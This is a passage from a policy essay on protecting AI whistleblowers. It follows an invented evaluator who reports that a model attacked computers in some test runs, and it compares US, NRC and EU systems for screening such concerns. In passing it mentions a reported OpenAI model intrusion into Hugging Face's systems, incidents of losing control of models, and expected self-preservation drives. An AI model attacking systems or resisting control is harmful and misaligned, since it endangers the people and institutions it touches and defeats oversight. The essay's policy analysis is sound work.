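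The experiments give good reason to doubt that jurors would find a confound in the logs on their own. They are weaker evidence that jurors would misjudge the evaluator, because jurors who end up thinking the dispute is close have good reason to find that her belief was reasonable.

### The evaluator before a jury

Jurors do not depend on the company or on any agency for their careers, and they will not need the company's cooperation after the trial. An agency may be reluctant to embarrass a developer whose cooperation it needs, and its leaders may serve a government that wants the industry to grow.

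Juries represent the people who would bear the risk. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will attack a hospital's computers, but engineering doesn't determine whether a 1% chance is serious enough for a sensible employee to tell the authorities. Courts have long asked juries to make this kind of judgment in negligence cases. Jurors from outside the industry may also be less used to its risks than people who work in it.

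Juries have previously sided with scientists who raised safety concerns. Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist at Mobil, told managers of its Japanese subsidiary in 1989 that their gasoline contained dangerous amounts of benzene. Mobil dismissed him, and a jury awarded him nearly $7 million. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil* (1998). In 2010 a jury awarded $1.37 million to Becky McClain, a molecular biologist who had complained about laboratory safety at Pfizer. She believed an engineered virus had made her ill, but the judge did not let the jury decide that claim.

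Awards of this size matter in California because, as LawAI points out, the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower provisions. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes, so a jury's award of damages is more likely to deter it.

In the invented case, the judge could also protect the jury from hindsight. If a later audit traced the six runs to a software bug, the judge could keep the audit from the jury on the question of reasonable belief. An ALJ could exclude the same audit but would already know what was in it.

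The judge should also give the jurors a verdict form with separate questions about whether the employee believed in the danger, whether she had reasonable cause, and whether her report contributed to her dismissal. The form would show which parts of the case she had won or lost, though not the jurors' reasons, and would discourage them from simply voting on whether they liked the company.

I think she would have a good chance of persuading nine of twelve jurors that her reading of the six runs was reasonable. The company's three skeptical reviewers would make its explanation credible, but jurors don't have to settle the technical dispute to ask why nobody, including her, repeated the runs. The scale of the harm is a bigger obstacle. If the judge excludes her expert on that point, the jury may never consider the rest of her case.

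## Expert and official screening of concerns outside AI

Labor Department investigators, administrative law judges and juries would consider the evaluator's concern only after the company had fired her. Parts of the US government screen concerns much earlier, when there may still be time to fix the problem. This screening mainly determines who must read a report and how they must respond.

### The Special Counsel's "substantial likelihood"

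The Office of Special Counsel is a federal agency that receives disclosures from federal employees and investigates retaliation against them. Section 1213 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out its procedure for disclosures. To use it, an employee, former employee or job applicant needs only a reasonable belief that the information shows wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Special Counsel then has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information shows this. The deadline was 15 days until Congress extended it in 2017.

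Section 1213 doesn't define "substantial likelihood", but it is a stricter test than the disinterested-observer test because a belief can be reasonable without being likely to be true. Suppose a federal scientist had found the six runs and reported that her agency was ignoring them. The Special Counsel would have to decide how much the three skeptics' views lowered the likelihood of a real danger, and could reject the disclosure while accepting that the scientist had good reason to worry.

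If the Special Counsel finds a substantial likelihood that a disclosure shows wrongdoing, the agency head must investigate and submit a signed report within 60 days, or longer if the Special Counsel agrees. This duty applies only if the whistleblower has worked for the agency, has applied to work there, or learned the information through a federal job. The report must describe the investigation, summarize the evidence, list any apparent violations and state what the agency will do. The whistleblower normally receives a copy and has 15 days to comment.

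The Special Counsel then decides whether the findings "appear reasonable" and can ask for a supplementary report. The Special Counsel sends the report and the employee's comments to the President and the congressional committees that oversee the agency. If the agency misses its deadline, the Special Counsel sends them the employee's information with a note that the agency did not report on time.

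Under this arrangement, the agency answers the technical question, even when the employee has accused it of getting that question wrong. The Special Counsel's staff do not need to understand the technology to notice that the agency has avoided the employee's main point in its report, and the employee can show them where to look. They are less likely to catch a mistake in a calculation that the employee never saw.

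Most disclosures end in a negative decision. The Special Counsel can still pass the information to the agency head if the employee consents, and the agency head must then explain what the agency has done or will do. If the Special Counsel does not pass the information on, the Special Counsel must give the employee reasons and name other offices that might help.

The employee keeps her protection after a negative decision. If her agency punishes her, she can complain to the same office under section 1214, and it determines whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the agency retaliated. If the Special Counsel drops that complaint too, she can take it to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which is not allowed to hold the Special Counsel's decision against her.

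### Fourteen days to judge credibility

An intelligence employee may have to disclose secrets to warn Congress about a serious problem. Federal law gives her a supervised way to report an "urgent concern". PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reprints the current version.

A US intelligence employee takes her complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who has 14 days to decide whether it "appears credible". The inspector general then sends a credible complaint to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The Director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress and may add comments. The committees should have the complaint within three weeks, although nobody has to establish by then that it is true.

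If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can contact the committees herself. She must first notify the Director and follow the Director's instructions for handling the information securely.

A negative verdict doesn't end an employee's protection. The law bans reprisals against her for complaining to the inspector general unless she knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true, so it protects an honest employee even if her evidence is weak. Another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects intelligence employees' disclosures but requires a reasonable belief.

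### The complaint that the Director held back

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. White House officials had told the employee that Trump pressed Zelenskyy to investigate Joe Biden, a potential election rival, and Biden's son. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, saw "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in the employee but found the complaint credible. He sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26.

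Maguire did not forward the complaint by the September 2 deadline. His office asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether he had to. The Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), dated September 3, concluded that he did not have to.

The Justice Department's lawyers did not dispute that the complaint was credible. They argued that it did not meet the definition of an urgent concern, which at the time had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the Director's authority. They said the call was diplomacy and the President was not a member of the intelligence community. Atkinson had argued that the Director's responsibilities included protecting elections from foreign interference. The lawyers replied that, even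 if so, the alleged misconduct had not occurred in an intelligence activity.

The Justice Department lawyers' reading of the statute was arguable, but they were badly placed to make the decision because the complaint involved the head of their department. According to the complaint, Trump had asked for Ukrainian investigators to meet with Attorney General William Barr. The complaint went to the department's Criminal Division, which declined to pursue it.

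Congress had the complaint by the time the Office of Legal Counsel released its opinion on September 25, according to Causes' *DOJ Explains Why it Withheld the Whistleblower Complaint Congress Just Received*. The employee had filed the complaint more than six weeks earlier, and the procedure should take three weeks. Trump announced Atkinson's removal the following April.

The federal inspectors general protested through their council, CIGIE. In an October 22 letter to the Justice Department, CIGIE (2019) wrote that the opinion had "effectively overruled" Atkinson. Law & Crime quotes the letter's warning that the opinion "could seriously undermine the critical role whistleblowers play".

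Three days later, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied that its opinion had not interpreted or altered the protections against retaliation. But the ban on reprisals covers complaints about activities "within the authorities and responsibilities" of the Director, and the office had just read similar words narrowly. An agency that wanted to punish the employee could therefore have argued that the ban did not apply, though the employee might still have relied on section 3234.

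Congress later took the power to decide what counts as an urgent concern away from the Director and the Justice Department. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2022 gave inspectors general sole authority over that decision (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The definition also now covers any federal intelligence activity that is a matter of national security, whether or not the Director is responsible for it.

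The procedure still has a strange gap. An employee can take her complaint straight to the committees if the inspector general rejects it or fails to pass it on accurately, but not if the inspector general accepts it and the Director then refuses to forward it. She can at least tell the committees that she has filed a complaint and when, so they can ask for it. The statute rules out judicial review, so she can't ask a court to order the Director to forward it.

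### Three colleagues and a technical dispute

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a very different procedure for its own employees and contractors, who can file a "differing professional opinion" to challenge the agency's official position on a technical, legal or policy question. In its directive on the program, the NRC (2023) sets no threshold for how strong the dissenter's evidence must be. The program manager checks whether the issue concerns the agency's mission, whether the agency has taken a formal position on it, and whether the dissenter is repeating an earlier objection without significant new information. Dissenters should normally discuss the issue with the responsible managers before filing.

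If the program manager accepts the case, a panel reviews it, normally with three members. Dissenters can list preferred panel members, and one member normally comes from that list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office. Members need the knowledge to evaluate the issue and cannot have authority over the dissenter. The agency should, as far as possible, exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position.

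The panel meets the dissenter and agrees on a written summary of the issues. It can examine records, interview people, and bring in outside specialists such as staff from a national laboratory. Its members should ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. This rule is stricter than the observer test, under which a decider can discount the views of colleagues with a stake in the outcome.

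The panel only advises, and the head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. An employee who disagrees has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. Contractors cannot appeal. The 2023 directive sets a goal of 135 business days for the decision and 77 for the appeal, so a dispute that uses all the time allowed, including the 15 days to appeal, would last more than ten months.

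The directive forbids reprisal against dissenters for taking part, whatever the result. They can also go to the agency's inspector general, the Special Counsel or Congress. But they must still carry out any work that follows from the agency's position unless the agency changes it.

The program can correct overreaction as well as complacency, and at least two of its panels have found that the NRC was wrong. In August 2017 the NRC reported five violations at the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska. A staff member filed a differing professional opinion arguing that the violations were unjustified, and the panel agreed. *Obstruction of Injustice*, a commentary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, describes the case. Another panel had supported a complaint that the agency improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia plant.

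In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant was operating outside its license. Its owner had calculated that three nearby faults could shake it harder than one of the earthquakes used in the license. The NRC compared the same figures with a stronger earthquake that the owner had already analyzed for another fault, and considered the plant safe. The panel reviewing Peck's dispute sided with the agency, and the executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014.

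Peck's dispute was partly about which earthquake to use for comparison, and more measurements of the faults would not have settled that. The panel could give the agency an informed answer, but Peck's belief could still have been reasonable.

The NRC has since revised the program to significantly reduce the time each case takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (March 6, 2026), so the 2023 goals may no longer apply. The change is part of a wider effort to speed up licensing. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that these debates lead to "a better, more defensible, more technically rigorous decision". The debates may improve decisions less often if panels have too little time to check the calculations.

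### Four uses of screening

Screeners can sort reports for action, decide whether the employee is protected, produce evidence for a later trial, or advise the employee before she discloses anything. A screener who is good at one of these tasks may be a poor choice for another.

All three systems sort reports. The Special Counsel decides which agencies must investigate, and the inspector general decides which complaints Congress should see urgently. The NRC sorts less at the start, because its program manager screens only for eligibility and leaves the merits to the panel. This takes more resources per case, but a strange-sounding concern is more likely to reach somebody who understands it.

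None of the three systems makes protection depend on the verdict. If a negative verdict removed protection, an employee would have to risk her job on an official's reading of her evidence, and many people with reasonable but uncertain concerns would keep quiet. A legislature could have a positive verdict establish that the employee's belief was reasonable, but still let her prove it in the usual way after a negative one. Employers would object that the screener had heard only one side, but they could still argue that they had dismissed her for another reason.

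Records from an official screening can later be used as evidence. When the NRC closes a case, it keeps the dissenter's submission, the panel's report and the decision for 30 years, and sometimes publishes them. For example, the NRC (2010) released a file from a dispute over how to close Generic Safety Issue 191, which concerned debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. The file includes a memo to the review panel and the responsible manager's statement of views on the appeal. In federal civil trials, Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge admit factual findings from an authorized government investigation unless they seem untrustworthy.

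A file like this is useful partly because of its date. If specialists had examined the evaluator's six runs within weeks, their notes would show what a competent person could conclude from the logs before any later audit or disaster. The notes could also hurt the evaluator's case, because a juror who learns that an official found no "substantial likelihood" of danger may decide that her belief was unreasonable. The judge would need to explain that the official had applied a stricter standard.

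Before filing, a dissenter can also get advice from the manager of the NRC's program, who may arrange a meeting with the decision-maker to look for a quick solution. Since 2024, the intelligence community's inspector general has had to give employees reasonable help putting a complaint in writing. The 14 days now start only when the employee confirms that she intends to go to Congress, which leaves time to talk first.

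Technical advice could have helped the evaluator more than anything a court did later. A specialist might have told her to fix the test environment and repeat the six runs before reporting them. But she would need to know whether the conversation was confidential, because if the specialist said the environment had caused the results and she reported the danger anyway, the company would use the advice to argue that she should have known better.

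### Early answers and interested officials

The best reason to screen concerns is that it might lead somebody to fix the problem. Curtis Overall waited more than three years for the NRC to investigate the broken screws at Watts Bar. An early review by people who understood ice condensers could have led to the inspection he wanted. But Overall could not have asked for a differing professional opinion, because he worked for the plant's owner, not the NRC. An AI developer's employee would be excluded from a similar process at a regulator for the same reason.

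Screeners can also bring expertise to a concern sooner than a court can. The NRC can choose panel members who know the subject, while a jury has to learn it from experts hired by the parties. But a thorough technical review takes time, and the inspector general can meet a 14-day deadline only because judging whether a complaint appears credible takes much less work. Of the three deadlines, only the inspector general's would have required a decision before the evaluator lost her job, three weeks after her report.

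The 2019 dispute shows that a screening system can fail even when the screener does the job well. Atkinson investigated and reached a decision on time, but it had no effect for weeks because the Director controlled the next step and the Justice Department supplied a legal reason not to take it. Disputing definitions is particularly useful to officials who want to stop a report, because they don't have to show that anything in it is wrong. In a technical case, an agency could try this by calling the employee's warning a difference of opinion about policy, which the urgent-concern procedure excludes.

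The other two systems also send the concern back to the institution the employee is criticizing. The Special Counsel sends it to the agency head, and the NRC normally leaves the decision to the office whose position the dissenter has challenged. The Special Counsel's procedure has the best safeguard against delay, because Congress receives the employee's information if the agency fails to report on time. If the urgent-concern procedure had worked this way in 2019, the intelligence committees would have received the complaint on September 3, regardless of the Justice Department's view of it.

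## Proposals for AI regulators, safety institutes and independent experts to screen concerns

An AI developer's employee cannot take her concern to the Special Counsel, the intelligence community's inspector general or an NRC panel, because they all serve government workers. The closest option open to her is the whistleblower channel that the EU AI Office launched in November 2025. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Like most of the official bodies and proposals in this field, the channel sorts reports for action. Fewer of these bodies and proposals would produce expert evidence or advise an employee before she reports anything.

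### The EU AI Office

According to the European Commission, people with a professional connection to a model's provider can report in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through an anonymous inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that these people include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. A contractor who had run the 400 tests in the invented case could therefore use this channel, though SB 53 would not cover her.

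Three dedicated staff members receive every report sent to the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit that helped produce Ganz and Koch's guide, gave the Commission some advice on the channel's policies. It calls the channel "expert-staffed" but doesn't say what the three staff members know about AI. A lawyer could decide whether a report concerns something the office can enforce, but would probably learn little from the six logs.

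The European AI Office has other staff who might judge whether a concern was reasonable. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes a staff of more than 125, including technology specialists, and a unit for AI safety. At the end of July 2026 the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

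The office restricts a whistleblower's report to three recipients. This protects the employee but makes it less likely that anyone reading the report can interpret the logs. The recipients could remove her name and pass the technical material to a specialist. Even then, if the office asked the company about six attacks in 400 runs, the company would know that only a handful of people had seen those results.

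According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 working days whether the case falls within its powers, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. By the time the company dismissed the evaluator, the office would only just have told her whether it could handle the case.

Unlike California's attorney general, the office can act on a dangerous model even if nobody has been hurt. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, require changes and impose fines.

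Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations. To be protected, an employee must have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that her information was true when she reported it and that it may show a violation. If her employer punishes her, she depends on the courts and authorities of the country whose law governs her job. The AI Office doesn't decide whether she had reasonable grounds.

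People can also use the channel to report other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, but the invitation to do so does not guarantee them protection. This limit may matter little in practice for the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee who thinks her company wrongly dismissed six attacks as a fault can report that it failed in this duty, without having to identify a broken promise in its own safety framework.

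People outside the EU can also use the channel. AIWI suggests that a Californian might want to because of its confidentiality and expertise, but warns that she would not gain EU protection from retaliation. SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators, so the evaluator could have lost her claim by using the EU channel instead of reporting to the state attorney general. She might have some protection under US securities law if her information showed that the company had misled its shareholders.

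The office has also opened channels for outsiders, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. A business that builds products on someone else's model can report the provider for neglecting its duties, which include risk assessment for the most powerful models. Such a business might notice the same strange behavior as an in-house evaluator and could report it without risking a job, though it may depend on the provider in other ways.

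### Sixty experts who can raise an alert

The AI Act also set up a scientific panel, to which the Commission appointed 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. A simple majority must approve an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu requires the alert to give facts and reasons, and it allows but does not require the Commission to then use its powers to investigate.

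"Reason to suspect" is a much lower threshold than the "substantial likelihood" that the US Special Counsel looks for. A panel member who thought a broken test environment probably explained the six runs could still vote for an alert, because a real attack would remain a serious possibility. But the panel might have trouble getting the evidence, because at least a third of its members (20 of the current 60) must authorize a request for a developer's documents, and the AI Office can refuse to pass the request on.

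On paper, the panel has more relevant expertise than any of the other official recipients. The European Commission says its members' fields include evaluating models, cyberattacks and the security of developers' own systems. Before the appointments, Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, worried that national quotas would keep out people who knew the most advanced models. At least 48 of the seats had to go to experts from the EU and four neighboring countries, with at least one from each member state. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wanted people with experience of testing models from outside the companies. At least some of the panel's members have this experience, including Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluation organization Apollo Research.

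Panel members must publish a declaration of their interests and may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers, but they can still have firm opinions. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee on the panel, signed the *Right to Warn* letter in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, another member, endorsed it. A company facing an alert would no doubt mention this. Supporting the letter doesn't make either of them wrong about a set of logs, but it shows how hard it would be to find 60 people who understand these models and have no prior view about the danger.

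Article 90 doesn't give employees a right to put a concern before the panel. An employee would have to use the whistleblower tool and hope that the office consulted the experts. The panel did hold a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The Commission's account of the panel, updated on November 5, mentions no qualified alerts.

### California and New York

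The evaluator in the invented case reported to California's attorney general, whose office runs a whistleblower hotline. LawAI points out that the attorney general is supposed to refer calls to the appropriate authority for review. This is sensible for reports of unpaid wages or illegal dumping, which state agencies handle, but much less useful for a warning about an AI model when nobody has broken a law, because there may be no appropriate authority.

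Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 protects employees who go to that office only when they report a violation of law, not when they warn of catastrophic risk. The state therefore receives developers' reports in one office and employees' warnings in another. Someone assessing the evaluator's report would want to compare it with the developer's latest risk summary, which the Office of Emergency Services holds.

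LawAI says both offices need access to specialized expertise and should work closely together. SB 53 doesn't require either office to have a machine-learning engineer read a report or to keep an employee's identity confidential. The lack of guaranteed confidentiality could deter employees from sending the detailed logs an engineer would need.

New York's general whistleblower law protects more warnings. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and applies to serious harm to even one person, so an evaluator there would not have to show that an attack could hurt more than 50 people. The law lets employees warn public bodies in general, but it doesn't ensure that the body they choose will understand an AI model's test results.

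### Better recipients

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft report for California's government, Bullock and Arnold (2025) suggested a secure hotline or office only for AI disclosures. Both worked at LawAI but were giving their own views. They expected that without one, nobody would clearly be in charge of assessing a warning or passing it to people who could act. They also expected companies to benefit, because trade secrets would go to officials who had procedures for protecting them.

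Their proposal specifies who should read a report but not what the reader should know. Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency that receives AI disclosures have technical expertise, or ready access to it, "sufficient to evaluate disclosures". Ready access is probably more realistic for a state attorney general. An office that receives a few reports a year has little reason to employ a machine-learning team, but it could arrange in advance to borrow specialists from a university or a federal agency.

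Ganz and Koch also want agencies to publish how many complaints they receive, how long they take to handle them and what the outcomes are. These figures would help an employee decide where to report a concern. If an agency took nine months and rejected nearly every complaint, she could go elsewhere or at least find a lawyer first.

The *Right to Warn* letter asked AI companies to create an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". A private organization could hire specialists at market salaries and would not answer to politicians. But the letter did not name one, and no company has to cooperate with such an organization.

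The law would not protect the employee either. SB 53 does not list private organizations among the recipients of protected reports, and Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the federal bill would probably not cover disclosures to watchdog groups. To adopt the letter's idea, a legislature would have to name the organization in the statute or set conditions for it to qualify. Otherwise the employee would be safer reporting to an attorney general, even one who could not understand her report, than to the experts.

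### Institutes as a source of evidence

CAISI, the American AI safety institute, had an annual budget of about $10 million in mid-2025, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding it into a center with 80 to 150 technical staff and operating costs of $67 million to $155 million a year. The center would test advanced models for dangerous behavior and give the President and the National Security Council emergency assessments of the most serious threats.

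The memo doesn't give this center a role in receiving employees' warnings. Adding one would be easy, because an insider will often know about an emergency before the center does, and the center's staff could repeat suspicious tests instead of just reading about them. Those tests would produce evidence about the model that the attorney general could use in deciding whether to act and that a court might later consider.

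As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given experts' opinions direct legal effect by letting state-approved private organizations certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injuries their models caused. But the experts would have assessed developers' precautions, and certification would not have helped an employee fired for raising a warning.

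None of these proposals would let an institute's finding decide whether an employee is protected. Ganz and Koch come closest in a recommendation about visas. Many people who work for AI developers need an employer to sponsor their stay in the United States, so they suggest letting a dismissed whistleblower stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that "the disclosed behaviour occurred". In the invented case, that behavior would presumably be the six attacks. An official who agreed with the three skeptics might therefore send a foreign evaluator home, even though her belief had been reasonable. It would be safer to ask whether she had reasonable grounds for her report, which is the standard in the rest of their guide.

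### A private second opinion

An employee may want expert advice before she reports anything. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a free service for people in this position. AIWI does not push them to make a disclosure. The process has five steps:

1. The employee writes a question that does not contain confidential information or identify her or her employer. She submits it through Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and receives login details. AIWI doesn't have her email address, so she must log in again to see any reply.
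2. AIWI's staff offer her an anonymous call to refine the question and discuss who should answer it. She can suggest researchers and can refuse to have the question sent to anyone whose name she doesn't know.
3. AIWI recruits experts who have no meaningful connection to her employer. They see the question only after they agree to keep it confidential.
4. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions. If there is time and everyone agrees, it can also run a Delphi round, in which experts typically answer separately, see each other's answers without names, and then revise their own.
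5. The employee decides what to do next. AIWI can refer her to a support organization that can discuss confidential facts under legal privilege. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

In AIWI's example, an employee called Tom wonders whether his company should publish its safety tests. AIWI's staff help him rephrase this as a more useful question about when developers should publish such tests and what leading developers have done. The answers take about three weeks.

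The evaluator could ask how to tell a real attack from a fault in the test environment, and what an evaluator should check before reporting a concern. AIWI tells users to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question, so she would have to leave out the figure of six runs out of 400, which any of the other four reviewers would recognize. Without it, the experts could tell her what to look for but not whether her logs contained it.

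This advice is still useful and would very likely include repeating the runs in a repaired environment. AIWI does not guarantee that it can find an expert or that the expert will be right.

The service leaves little evidence. By default the employee doesn't learn the experts' names, so she may struggle to call them as witnesses if they shared her alarm. The company will also have trouble finding out if they didn't share it. But a court could order AIWI to hand over anything it had not yet deleted, and the company's lawyers could ask her under oath whom she had consulted and what they said. An employee who receives a discouraging answer should therefore take it seriously and, if she still disagrees, write down why.

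### What could go wrong with institute screening

The case for letting a safety institute assess these concerns is fairly strong, because its staff can act sooner than a court and may already have tested the company's earlier models.

But CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it needs the developers' cooperation. An institute that tells a company it ignored a danger may get less access to the next model. To avoid this, it can call the evidence inconclusive. That is often true, so an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the institute is being careful or timid. Its specialists may also have ties to developers, as may the neutral experts a court might appoint.

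Legal powers would make the center less dependent on developers' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to study whether the center needs a right of access to models and the power to subpoena information. The EU AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models, so developers cannot punish it by ending a partnership. However, it faces political pressure. KIRO 7 reports that the EU's recent fines on technology companies have annoyed President Trump and that the EU relies heavily on American software.

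Letting the institute's finding decide whether an employee is protected would make this problem worse, because each finding in an employee's favor would help her sue a company whose cooperation the institute needed. Institute staff who would readily tell the company in private that a result worried them might hesitate to sign such a finding.

Institutes also have no authority over employment and no experience judging why a manager dismissed someone. That is a good reason not to have them judge motive, but their knowledge of models should still be used. The NRC and the Labor Department divide the work in much this way.

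Missing evidence is a more serious problem. An institute that received only the evaluator's memo would know less than any of the five reviewers. It would need the logs, the test environment and the same version of the model.

If the institute received only the model, it could run its own tests, but it might run too few. If the true attack rate is 1.5%, 200 runs would miss the behavior about 5% of the time. But the true rate could be as low as 0.7%, and 200 runs would then miss it about a quarter of the time. If some unusual feature of the company's environment provoked the attacks, the institute might never see one in a different environment, however many tests it ran.

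Suppose the institute saw no attacks in 200 runs and reported "no evidence of danger". The company would show this result to the jury. It should not hurt the evaluator's case if it came after her report, but if it came before, she would have to explain why she was still worried. This makes it risky to ask for an official opinion before reporting a concern, even though a careful employee might do so.

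A legislature could reduce the risk by barring employers from using an institute's negative conclusion to show that a belief was unreasonable. A similar rule already stops the Merit Systems Protection Board from holding the Special Counsel's decision against an employee. But the jury would still need to hear about the test results if the evaluator knew of them. The institute could help by explaining what it had tested, what it could not test, and which explanations were still possible. Such a report would be fairer to the evaluator than a one-line verdict, and more useful to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

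### If the attorney general had asked for help

Suppose California's attorney general had an arrangement with CAISI and sent it the evaluator's report within a few days. CAISI would ask the company for the logs and for access to the model and the test environment. If the company agreed, CAISI's engineers could repair the environment and repeat the tests. They might well finish within the three weeks, but SB 53 would not stop the company from dismissing the evaluator before the results arrived.

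If the attacks continued in the repaired environment, the three skeptics would lose their best explanation, and the company would find it very hard to argue that her alarm had been unreasonable. If the attacks stopped, the skeptics would probably have been right about the model, but the company still could not claim that the answer had been obvious when she reported her concern.

The company could also refuse to cooperate, perhaps saying that its own reviewers had already examined the runs and that the model was too sensitive to share. CAISI could not force it to cooperate, and the attorney general might have no legal violation to investigate. In the EU, the AI Office could order the company to provide the documents and fine it for refusing.

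Under the federal bill, a refusal would at least help the evaluator argue that the company had mishandled the danger. It would come too late to support her original report, but she could make a new disclosure about the refusal, with much better grounds than a three-to-two split among her colleagues.

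## How adjudicators treat a concern on which experts disagree

AI safety specialists don't mostly agree, so a three-to-two split among reviewers is less surprising than it would be in a field where they did. The adjudicator hearing the evaluator's case can't wait for the specialists to settle their argument, and so needs some rule for what the disagreement means.

### How far the experts disagree

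The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI systems "varies greatly". Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. The report relies on evidence published before December 2025, months before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems.

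AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10% and the mean about 18%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

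The survey has weaknesses. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts released the results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the questions. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. A lawyer could make the field seem urgent or relaxed by choosing which question to quote.

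More recent forecasts show the same spread. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey that asked when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), and 2037 among the public. The groups gave much closer forecasts of the longest tasks AI would manage by the end of 2026, with medians between three and four hours.

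Medians also hide disagreement within each group. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes an earlier round, in which experts in the top quartile expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while those in the bottom quartile expected 10%.

To find out what explains these differences, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters, with some respondents seeing AI as a tool that people can control and switch off and others expecting advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with different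 goals will pursue the same sub-goals.

Field's data can't establish that the skeptics just need to read more, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about ten of his respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program, and this group knew slightly less than the others about some ordinary machine-learning concepts. In court, each side could use the survey to attack the other's expert.

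Experts still disagreed after the incidents of summer 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, a third thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% thought it not at all plausible.

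### What they are disagreeing about

Specialists who disagree about a model may disagree about a measurement, what it implies, or how much risk is acceptable. Only disputes over the measurement and its implications are technical.

The three skeptics in the invented case dispute the measurement. Repairing the test environment and repeating the runs could in principle settle the dispute.

Suppose instead that all five reviewers accepted that the model had attacked, but one thought it did so only because the environment resembled a hacking exercise. That reviewer would be disputing what the runs imply about the model's behavior outside the laboratory. This question is still technical, but it is harder to answer because it requires a prediction and the relevant experiments may not exist.

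Even if everyone agreed that there was a 1% chance of a serious attack after release, one reviewer might consider this tolerable for a useful product and another might find it outrageous. Neither would be making a technical mistake. Their training helps them estimate the risk, but it gives them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should have to accept.

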